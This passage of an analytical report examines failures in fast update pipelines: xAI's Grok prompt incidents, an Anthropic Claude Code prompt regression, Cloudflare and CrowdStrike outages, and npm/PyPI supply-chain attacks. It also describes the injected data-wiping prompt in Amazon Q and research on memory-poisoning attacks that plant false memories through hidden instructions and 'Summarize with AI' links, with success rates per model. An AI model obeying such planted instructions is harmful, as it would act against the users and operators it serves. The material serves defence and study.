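Less than eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that helped to assemble Grok's instructions. The update accidentally restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok posted antisemitic material and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI also removed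 a directive from the prompt on 8 July. xAI later said it had deleted the outdated code and restructured the system.

If xAI's account is right, the prompt that Grok received could change without anyone editing the prompt file, so a review rule that covered only edits to that file would have missed the fault. xAI could have used software to compare the complete text sent to the model with the last version a reviewer approved, and to stop the update before the first reply if it found an unexplained difference.

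Editing the prompt did not fix all of Grok's problems either. Days later, xAI found that the newly released Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or the company had said. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI changed the prompts and published the details. Willison (2025) thought the most relevant change was a new line requiring Grok to base its answers on independent analysis. But according to Maginative (2025), Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. An operator can change a prompt within minutes, but the retraining needed to remove the cause can take months.

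### Whether xAI's remedies held

The monitoring team did poorly in its first serious test, the July incident. Grok's posts were public and openly antisemitic, but they continued for most of a day.

Publishing the prompts did not warn outsiders. xAI partly blamed an instruction telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, but Willison found that this wording had never appeared in the published prompts. Staff copied prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each one automatically when it went into use.

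xAI kept up the practice for some months. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded that the company regularly released the full prompts for several Grok products. Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their most advanced systems. But on 31 May 2026 SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub, showed that the last change to xAI's collection was six months old. xAI may have left its prompts alone all that time. Given how often it edited them in 2025, it more likely stopped publishing the edits.

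Outsiders have even less evidence about xAI's review rule and monitoring team. The company did not respond to the safety survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the first time it had failed to respond since the index began.

### A prompt change that passed weeks of tests

Reviewing and testing a prompt before release may still miss a fault, as happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make a wordy new model, Opus 4.7, more concise. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Staff had tested the line internally for several weeks and seen no decline, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

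While investigating users' complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one with a broader set of tests. One test showed that the new line had lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April, after four days. Testing it for another month with the original tests would probably have made no difference.

Suppose a new instruction lowers the share of test tasks a coding agent completes from 70% to 67%. With 100 separate tasks for each version, the measured difference has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the drop. With 2,000 tasks for each version, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, and the drop would usually stand out.

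The fault was harder to find because Anthropic released other changes at around the same time. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, and it reversed this on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March it released a change meant to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug made the software discard it again at every later turn. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic did not fix it until 10 April. Each change affected different users at different times, so at first staff could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation.

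Anthropic then promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Any change that might make the model less capable will also go through a "soak period" of observation before wider release, and will be rolled out gradually. More staff will use exactly the same version as the public. Anthropic did not say how long a soak period would last, or whether an urgent correction could skip it.

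### The malicious prompt in Amazon Q

Malicious instructions can also reach a model inside a software update. In July 2025 an attacker put a prompt into Amazon Q, a coding assistant extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. The prompt directed the agent to wipe data.

The attacker told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the extension's public code, on 13 July. They said they were given "admin credentials on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Amazon published the altered extension, version 1.84.0, on 17 July. Security researchers reported the problem on 23 July, and Amazon released a clean version the next day, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). The altered version was therefore current for about a week.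 Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, but how many received the altered version is unknown.

The malicious prompt bypassed Amazon's review. A service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, automatically built and tested proposed changes, including those from strangers. AWS (2025) explained that an attacker's proposal could run code during this process and copy an access token from the build machine's memory. The token for Amazon Q gave write access to the repository, so the attacker could add the prompt directly. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) acknowledged that the release process then included it automatically. A token without write access would have prevented this, but a stricter human reviewer would not have, because the attacker needed nobody's approval.

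AWS said no customers were harmed because a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. Amazon was lucky, since none of its own controls had stopped the code in the six days before outsiders reported it. AWS revoked the token and withdrew the bad version, but as with other compromised software packages, it could not remove the copies people had already installed, so it asked customers to update them.

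The public account is still incomplete. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told The Stack that no outsiders had seen the pull request used to extract the token. He also believed the weakness had affected more than the two repositories AWS named.

After the attack, AWS suggested that its customers build only proposals from trusted accounts. In 2026, researchers found a related weakness in some of AWS's own repositories, which checked account numbers so loosely that an outsider could get past the filter. For example, a filter that merely looks for the trusted number 12345 would also accept 9123456. AWS (2026) reported that it had fixed the main problem within 48 hours, checked its other public repositories and found no sign that anyone else had exploited it.

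### Links that plant memories

An attacker who can't access the operator's prompt or software may still be able to change what one person's assistant remembers. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this with web buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it may favour that company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

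Over 60 days, the researchers found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, mostly by examining links in email. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Promoters of free software for adding such buttons described it as a "growth hack".

These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. It found that the method worked better on some assistants than on others, and that several previously reported attacks on its own Copilot no longer worked.

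### How often memory poisoning works

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each step of such an attack on six models current in spring 2026. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and asked an assistant to process the documents. The instructions were meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. Some of these memories concerned preferences or beliefs, and others concerned actions, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address.

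The researchers used one AI model to write attack wording and another to criticise its failures, and repeated this until they had a template that worked across many documents. They then tested whether the assistant retrieved the false memory and acted on it in a new conversation without the document.

| Model | False preference saved | False instruction about actions saved | Preference affected a related conversation | Instruction affected a related task |
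|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 7% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 67% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 81% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96% | 89% | 85% | 80% |

*Results from Pulipaka and colleagues for assistants that choose what to save. The last two columns count only cases in which the assistant had retrieved the false memory.*

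The full attack worked in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% of related tasks that involved actions. It rarely worked when the later request was unrelated. For instance, a false memory about cloud providers would probably do nothing until the user asked about them, which could be months later.

The low figure of 3% came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which mostly refused to save instructions about actions. Once such a memory was in place, even Sonnet acted on it 60% of the time, so the best time to stop the attack is probably before the assistant saves the memory.

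The attack also worked on commercial websites, planting the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT and 24 of 25 on Claude. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these trials show that real products are vulnerable but don't measure how often an untested attack would succeed.

With the most carefully optimised warning in the system prompt, the share of false preferences that were saved fell to 6% or less on every model. When the researchers adapted the attack to the warning, the share rose from 6% to 65% on Kimi but stayed at zero on Sonnet and Gemini.

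Assistants that save memories more readily may also be easier to poison. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, running on the same model. Hermes saved the attacker's material in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Of these saved memories, 65% influenced a later session in Hermes and 17% did in OpenClaw. Averaged over the types of attack, attacks succeeded at both steps about 43% of the time against Hermes and 5% against OpenClaw. Hermes saves more freely and puts its memories into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw has to search for them. The comparison covers only two agents, which also differ in other ways.

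Software that looks for suspicious commands misses many of these attacks. The best detector Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs, such as an order to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. They recommended recording where each memory came from, so the agent could give a memory from a web page less weight than one from the user.

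Correct memories can offer some protection, much as legitimate traffic pulls back the centre of Kloft and Laskov's detector. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), an agent running on a Llama model accepted about 99% of the poisoned entries but rarely acted on them when it already had good examples and retrieved only three memories at a time. The attack succeeded more often when the agent retrieved ten.

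### Harm to one user and harm to everyone

A false memory usually affects one person or team, which limits what an attacker can achieve with each success. If a poisoned web page works on 40% of the assistants that read it, 25,000 assistants must read it to affect 10,000 users. By contrast, the changes to Grok's prompt affected everyone who read its replies, and a single write to Amazon's repository could reach every programmer who installed the update.

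But small attacks can last longer. Thousands of people saw Grok's antisemitic posts, and xAI switched Grok off the next day. A person whose assistant slightly favours one supplier has little reason to complain, and the operator may see nothing unusual in its overall figures. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that a poisoned memory can affect every request that recalls it for as long as it is stored. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but most people will probably do this only after they suspect a problem.

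Some memories also affect more than one user. *MEMORY Wins All* describes an attack on a recommendation system in which the attacker writes a product description that the system stores as its memory of the product. Because of that memory, the system keeps promoting the product in later recommendations. In another attack, compromised agents persuade others to copy a goal into their own memories. An operator whose users share a memory should therefore control changes to it as strictly as changes to a system prompt.

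### Who may give instructions

An assistant can't tell from the words alone whether "the developer has approved this" is true. OpenAI's Model Spec therefore ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default. If a user's message contains a supposed note from the developer, the model should normally treat it as coming from the user. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

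These rules work only if the software correctly labels the source of each piece of text. The "Summarize with AI" buttons get around them by placing the company's instruction in the box where the user types, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's own. A product could avoid this by marking pre-filled text as coming from a website, or by showing the user the exact memory and asking for approval before saving it.

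Checking identity also fails when an attacker has real credentials, as at Amazon, or when an employee misuses their own, as at xAI. In those cases the operator needs a second person's approval that the person submitting the change can't bypass.

### Whether cautious changes need less proof

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should scrutinise requests to unlock behaviour more than requests to be more careful. If someone poses as the operator in the user's turn and asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would follow that request from the user too.

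A short calculation shows the reasoning. Let p be the probability that an instruction is genuine, B the benefit of following a genuine one and H the harm of following a false one. Following it is worthwhile on average if pB > (1 − p)H, which means that

p > H/(B + H).

Suppose a message asks a shop's chatbot to give refunds without receipts. If B is 1 and H is 99, the chatbot should comply only if it is more than 99% sure that the message is genuine. Suppose another message asks the chatbot to stop giving advice about medicine doses. If B is 10 and H is 1, being 10% sure is enough.

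The main objection is that an attacker may want the system to be too cautious. A rival could try to make a shop's chatbot refuse every order, or a vandal could make a medical assistant refuse every question. The SpamBayes attacks that blocked a victim's legitimate email worked in a similar way. If the false restriction on medicine doses would leave patients without advice they need, H might be 30 instead of 1, and the chatbot would have to be more than 75% sure. Attackers also have more reason to forge a restriction if it covers the whole service, which lowers p.

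Operators can also find it hard to tell which changes are cautious. The February instruction to Grok restricted the sources it could use, but this hid criticism of Musk and Trump. Anthropic's word limit restricted what Claude Code could write and made it worse at coding. An operator who let staff skip review for anything described as a restriction would have let both changes through.

The asymmetry is therefore reasonable for a restriction that affects only the person asking for it and is easy for them to undo. For a change that affects everyone, the operator has to know who is asking and what the restriction would block. As an exception for emergencies, it could let one authorised employee switch off a faulty feature for, say, four hours, and require a second person to approve anything longer. Under such a rule, one employee could have stopped Grok from posting in July as soon as the first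 antisemitic posts appeared, without waiting for anyone to find the outdated code. An attacker who stole that employee's password could have done the same, but for only four hours if the rule also barred the account from repeating the shutdown without approval.

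## Cloudflare's bot detector, updated every few minutes

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, passing on requests and blocking attacks. It recognises bots with a machine-learning model that needs constant corrections, because the people who run bots keep changing their methods. On 18 November 2025, one of these corrections took down much of the network. Another change meant to protect customers caused a second outage 17 days later, and no attacker was involved in either.

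### A file rebuilt every five minutes

The model gives each request a bot score. A score of 1 means the request is definitely automated, and website owners can write rules that block requests with low scores. The model bases each score on *features*, traits of a request that help to tell people from programs. A *feature file* lists these features. Cloudflare (2025) explained after the November outage that a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and the company sent each new version to every machine on its network. That makes 288 files a day, too many to review by hand.

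New versions of the model itself went through more checks than the feature file, which went straight to everyone. By 2022, each new version first ran in "shadow mode", scoring live traffic without affecting it, according to Cloudflare's *Evolving our machine learning to stop mobile bots*. Large customers could also choose whether to receive new models automatically, according to Cloudflare's documentation page *Machine Learning Models*.

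### The outage of 18 November 2025

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database used to generate the feature file. Engineers wanted queries to run under the account of the person who made them, so that one user's bad query could not affect others. As a side effect, accounts could now see the description of each table in two places. The query that generated the feature file listed a table's columns without specifying which place to look, so it began to return duplicates.

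The traffic software had reserved memory for 200 features, and the model used about 60, but the duplicates pushed the file over the limit. Cloudflare said the file doubled in size, but going from about 60 features to more than 200 would mean more than tripling the number, and Cloudflare did not explain the difference in its account. The newer version of the traffic software had no way to handle an oversized file, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version, which Cloudflare was still replacing, kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Sites that blocked bots by score then turned away large numbers of real people.

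Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part they had already updated. The network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files went out, until the whole cluster had the update and every file was bad. Staff found this so unusual for an internal error that they suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time.

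Cloudflare lists the first errors at 11:28 in its timeline but at 11:20 in its text. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Staff first focused on a storage service that was failing as a result, and tried to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. At 14:24 they stopped the production of new files and finished testing an old one, and by 14:30 they had sent it to every machine. Most traffic then recovered. Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06.

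Staff needed about two hours to find the cause and almost another hour to replace the file. An automatic rollback would not have required a diagnosis. But the previous file might also have been bad, since good and bad files were alternating, so the system would have needed a record of which files had run without errors.

### The outage of 5 December 2025

In early December Cloudflare was rushing to protect its customers from a vulnerability in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. Its firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection, and staff wanted to raise this to one megabyte to catch attacks placed later in a request. They released that change gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). Then they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. The tool did not affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off through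 a separate system that reached every server within seconds.

They did this with a kill switch designed for quickly disabling a misbehaving firewall rule. It had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules. The older traffic software correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced, found none and returned an error. This bug had been in the code for years. From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, it cut off customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts went off within three minutes. Once staff issued the reversal, it reached the whole network in about a minute, so they had spent most of the 25 minutes working out what to reverse.

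Cloudflare had a similar outage in 2019. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, described a new firewall rule that passed its tests, reached the whole network in seconds and exhausted the processors for 27 minutes. Staff had meant to release the rule in a trial mode that records what it would block without blocking anything, but the software still had to run the rule, which used up the processors. Such a trial protects customers only from a rule's wrong verdicts, not from the effects of running it.

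After that outage, Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages, except during active attacks. In 2025 the faults came through a feature file and a kill switch instead. An operator that adds safeguards only to the channel that failed last time can expect the next fault to come through a different one.

### Why CrowdStrike's customers could not hold back its update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which protects company computers, had the same kind of gap. Customers could run the newest version or stay one or two versions behind, so that others would encounter new faults first. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), that choice covered the software and the machine-learning models inside it, but not the detection rules, which CrowdStrike sent separately as data files. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a faulty rules file that crashed Windows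 computers. The fault affected every version since February, so running a slightly older one gave little protection. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. About 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a rule that used 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20. The program that checked new rules was also written for 21, so it approved the file. Earlier tests and four earlier releases had put a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the software had never tried to read the missing input. Staff became more confident in this part of the system because of those successful releases, even though the releases had never used it. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages, pausing after each to take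 measurements, and lets customers choose when and where to receive them.

### Staged release and the last good file

Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that it had finished "Code Orange: Fail Small", the programme of reforms it began after the two outages. Before the reforms, the company released software in stages, first to its own employees' traffic, then to some free customers and then to growing shares of everyone else. An automatic system could reverse a release at any stage. Changes to configuration, such as the feature file and the kill switch, skipped these stages and could reach 90% of servers within seconds. In its plan for the reforms, Cloudflare conceded that changes rarely need to spread that fast.

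A tool named Snapstone now packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically if measurements worsen. Cloudflare wrote that this covers "most cases", so some changes may still go out all at once.

The measurements come from the system that already supervised software releases. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, gives the example of HTTP 500 errors, which a server returns when it fails to complete a request. A team might require that fewer than 0.1% of requests end this way over ten minutes. The system looks at the machines running the new version, so the average for the whole network doesn't hide a fault there. Cloudflare also replays data from past incidents to learn how quickly its checks would have reacted.

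Suppose a new feature file goes first to the machines handling 1% of traffic and crashes them all, and the system reverses it ten minutes later. This loses as many requests as a six-second outage of the entire network.

Releasing each file in stages would leave some customers with older data. If a file had to spend ten minutes in each of four stages, it would reach the last customers 40 minutes after its release, and the query would have produced eight more files by then. Cloudflare would not have to slow down the query, because several files could move through the stages at once. It already overlaps releases this way in the system that runs customers' own programs, where it started more than 50 releases in one week. A constant lag of about 40 minutes for the last customers seems a small loss for this detector. Cloudflare judged that if its machines had ignored the bad file and let traffic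 through, the worst result would have been less finely tuned bot detection.

On the system that runs customers' programs, Cloudflare updates free customers first and sends changes more slowly to the most critical groups. A bad release therefore mainly affects free customers, who probably do not think of themselves as testers.

The simplest reform might have prevented the November outage without any staging. A machine that can't read a new file now keeps using the old one. If it has no usable old file, it either "fails open", letting traffic through without the check, or "fails closed", stopping the traffic. Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot detection, since a few extra bots do less harm than an outage. For a system that checks passwords, failing closed would usually be safer. Old data also helped on 5 May 2026, when the registry for Germany's .de addresses published broken security signatures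 that made millions of sites unreachable. Cloudflare reported that its address-lookup service reduced the effect by continuing to give out older answers.

Cloudflare also changed its emergency access. During both 2025 outages, its own security tools kept some staff out of the systems they needed to repair, partly because the outages had broken tools those systems depended on. Staff hit the same obstacle in 2019 and had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. Cloudflare has since set up backup ways into 18 key services, and more than 200 employees rehearsed using them on 7 April 2026. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access. Giving it to more people makes a quick repair more likely but also gives attackers more accounts worth stealing.

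### The outage caused by the reforms

Work on the programme itself caused another outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet. Staff had been removing unwanted addresses by hand, and engineers wrote a program to do this more safely. According to Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, the program was supposed to request a list of the address blocks awaiting deletion. It left the relevant setting blank, so the server returned every block, and the program began to delete them all.

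An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, and the rest survived only because it worked through them gradually. Stopping it did not restore the deleted records. Staff restored about 800 blocks within two and a half hours of the first withdrawals, but for the other 300 they had to rebuild settings on every machine, which took until 23:03. (Tuber and Trumic put the outage at 6 hours and 7 minutes, but the times in their table add up to an hour less.) Cloudflare was still building a system to save snapshots of such data and restore them quickly.

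The faulty code was in Cloudflare's codebase for 15 days before it went into use. Staff had tested what happens when a customer removes an address, but not what happens when a program does so unprompted, and the delay didn't help because nobody used it to run that test.

Cloudflare's record has been better since then. As of late October 2026, its list of posts about outages showed six outages of its own services between June 2025 and February 2026, and none in the following eight months. The list includes only incidents the company chose to write about, but it had written about embarrassing ones before.

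### What an attacker could still get through

Operators notice crashes quickly. In each of the three outages that stopped web traffic across Cloudflare's network, an automated test or alert flagged the problem within three minutes.

| Incident | First alert or staff response | Fault stopped | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2 July 2019 | 3 minutes | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | No figure given | 78 minutes | About 99% after 10 days |
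| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | 3 minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 3 minutes | 24 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 20 February 2026 | 17 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |

*Times run from the first harm or, where the company did not give that, from the release of the change.*

We can learn little from these times about a fault that produces no errors. On 18 November, for example, the older traffic software ran normally but gave every visitor a score of zero. A check that counted only HTTP 500 errors would have missed the fault.

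An attacker who could alter the feature file would probably choose a change that is even harder to detect, such as removing two features that expose a particular botnet (a group of hijacked computers that one person controls). The file would have 58 features instead of 60, all in the correct format, so no machine would reject it and fall back to the old one. The botnet's requests would succeed, so the error rate would not rise, and the file would pass every stage of a rollout that measured only errors.

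To catch such a file, the operator must also measure verdicts. Cloudflare's *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* describes tracking how the model performs on particular kinds of traffic, such as visitors who use the Chrome browser. This would reveal a broad fault like the zero scores but could easily miss the botnet. If Chrome accounts for half of all traffic, a botnet that sends one request in 10,000 and pretends to use Chrome makes up only one in 5,000 of that group's requests. The fixed set of known attacks that Bursztein recommended for spam filters would catch the change only if it included this botnet.

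Attackers can also target specific customers. A rule that harms one bank does nothing in the early stages, while only employees and free customers receive it. The December bug was accidental, but it affected only customers who combined the older traffic software with a certain set of firewall rules, so a first stage without any such customers would also have looked healthy.

An attacker who can make each new file unreadable could exploit the fallback to keep every machine on the old file, and the detector would stop adapting to new bots. If the machines have no old file, failing open would let the attacker's bots through unscored. Keeping the last good file is still the right default, but the operator should set a maximum age for it and alert staff when machines reject several files in a row.

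The accidents do offer some lessons about attacks. In November, a change to database permissions altered the feature file that every machine received, though nobody had edited the file or the bot detector. An attacker with access to that database might not have needed access to anything else. After the outage, Cloudflare said it would check the files it generates itself as strictly as those that users submit, which should help against sabotage as well as mistakes. After the February outage, it planned a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or too widely. This would slow a hostile program as well as a broken one, though a patient attacker could stay below the limit.

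An attacker might not have been able to use the same bugs. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) reported that the company's own analysis and an outside review had found the July bug impossible to exploit. But an attacker who could publish CrowdStrike's rules would not need a bug, because they could write a valid rule that failed to detect their own malware.

An outage can also weaken other defences while it lasts. A company that bypasses Cloudflare to stay online loses Cloudflare's protection, and an attacker might cause an outage for that reason. Krebs on Security (2025) advised organisations to ask what emergency routing changes they had made during the November outage, who had approved them, and whether anyone planned to undo them.

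On 31 August 2026 Cloudflare launched Adaptive Intelligence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence to rewrite bot rules on the fly* (2026). Cloudflare's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* explains that the model behind the bot score now retrains continuously on live traffic instead of waiting for a scheduled release. Cloudflare also planned to add short-lived rules, each aimed at one attack and withdrawn after a random interval. Because the rules expire quickly, a bad one should do limited damage, provided the system does not keep generating the same mistake. Continuous retraining also exposes the model to the kind of gradual poisoning that Kloft and Laskov analysed, because bot operators supply part of the traffic.

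## Waiting periods for new software releases

Cloudflare decides how fast its own files reach its machines, but AI companies can only choose when to accept new versions of the software packages that outsiders write for them. Since 2025, many programmers have made it a rule to wait until a release is a few days old before installing it. They call this waiting period a *cooldown*.

Programmers get most packages from a *registry*, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A maintainer uploads a new version with a password or access token, and within seconds anyone can download it. Someone who steals the password or token can publish malware as the next version of a package that thousands of projects already use.

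Automatic updating then spreads the new release. Many projects ask for "version 1.0.0 or any later compatible one", so the next installation fetches the newest compatible version. Others *pin* their packages to an exact version but let a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot propose updates. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations in a Datadog study had used at least one package within a day of its release.

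The attack on axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million weekly downloads, shows how quickly a malicious release can spread. Attackers uploaded a malicious version at 00:20 on 31 March 2026. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reports that Dependabot made the first upgrade researchers saw in a public project five minutes later. At least 895 public projects upgraded to a malicious version. Bots opened 154 of the pull requests, 95 of those went into the projects' main code, and in 50 cases a bot also gave the final approval. One project had the malware in its main code 56 minutes after the upload.

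### Chalk and debug

In September 2025 an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into revealing their login details. The attacker then published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other small tools, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* counted 18 packages with more than 2.6 billion downloads a week between them. The added code ran in web browsers and replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses so that payments would go to the attacker. Other programmers noticed, and npm removed the malicious versions after about two hours.

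Reports of that attack first appeared on 8 September. Pulsedive's *NPM Compromise* describes how reports of a worm named Shai-Hulud followed a week later and how GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 packages. The worm used each victim's stolen npm token to infect the packages that victim maintained, so one stolen credential could lead to hundreds of malicious updates.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM, a component of many AI systems, lets a program send requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in a single format. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* put its downloads at 95 million in the month before the attack of 24 March 2026.

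*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives LiteLLM management's account of the attack. The company's build system ran Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that attackers had already compromised, without pinning its version. The build system kept its publishing credentials where every step could read them, so the altered scanner could take the credential for PyPI. The attackers then uploaded two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They did not change the main source code on GitHub, so even a careful review of that code would not have revealed the attack.

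| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They upload version 1.82.8, which runs its malware whenever Python starts |
| 11:48 | FutureSearch, an AI company, discovers the malware |
| 12:30 | FutureSearch warns that 1.82.7 is malicious too |
| 12:44 | Bots flood the public bug report, and the attackers use a maintainer's account to close it |
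| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions |

*Times from FutureSearch, LiteLLM's management and the security company Integrity360.*

FutureSearch found the malware by accident. A plugin in one engineer's copy of Cursor had installed LiteLLM because another package needed it. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Without that bug, the malicious versions would probably have stayed online longer.

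LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reported that the versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, which would be until about 11:19. This seems inconsistent with Integrity360's timeline, because FutureSearch, the first to report the malware to PyPI, did not discover it until 11:48. The versions were probably live for over an hour. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 to check their machines.

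At the usual rate, LiteLLM would have had about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes. Only some of these would have been malicious, since many projects specify an older version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of software, were safe because it used fixed versions of its packages.

The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and the keys programmers use to log in to servers, and sent them to the attackers. On server clusters, it also tried to install a backdoor on every machine. LiteLLM was one of several targets in a five-day campaign that stole 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations, according to the security company StepSecurity. Nobody has separated out LiteLLM's share.

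Deleting a malicious version from the registry does not undo such a theft. Victims also have to replace every credential the malware could have read, and they can easily miss one. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) describes a similar attack in May 2026, after which the software company Grafana Labs began replacing its tokens the same day but overlooked one. Attackers used it to keep reading the company's code, and five days later they demanded a ransom.

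### Woodruff's proposal and the evidence for it

The security engineer William Woodruff argued for waiting in a November 2025 post titled *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. An attacker may hold a stolen credential for weeks or months before using it, he argued, but once the malicious version is public, somebody usually finds it within hours or days. In eight of the ten attacks he examined, the window between release and discovery was less than a week. A 14-day wait would have avoided all but one of the attacks. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Woodruff also called cooldowns "literally free" in most cases, because the tools already support them.

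Ten attacks are a small sample. Even if they were a random selection, eight out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The sample also leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered yet, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is.

A later review covered 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. According to GitHub's summary of the review, a waiting period could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases before anyone installed them. GitHub does not say how many releases that was or how detection times were distributed, but other accounts give detection times for several well-known attacks.

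| Package | Date | Time online |
|---|---|---|
| ua-parser-js | October 2021 | About 4 hours |
| Ledger Connect Kit | December 2023 | About 5 hours |
| xz | February–March 2024 | About 5 weeks |
| Nx | August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours |
| chalk, debug and others | September 2025 | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM | March 2026 | 40 minutes by its own account, probably over an hour |
| axios | March 2026 | About 3 hours |
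| durabletask (Microsoft) | May 2026 | About 2 hours |

*Sources include Rapid7's *NPM Library (ua-parser-js) Hijacked* (2021), the security company Socket, Datadog, GitHub and Schneider.*

Detection took most of this time. Somebody alerted npm to the malicious Nx packages a little over four hours after their release, and npm removed them within another hour. Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, released a fix 40 minutes after it got the alert.

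A one-day wait would have avoided every attack in the table except xz, so the table gives no reason to prefer three or seven days over one. But a longer wait does allow for attacks that take longer to find. Two of Woodruff's ten attacks lasted more than a week.

### How waiting became a default

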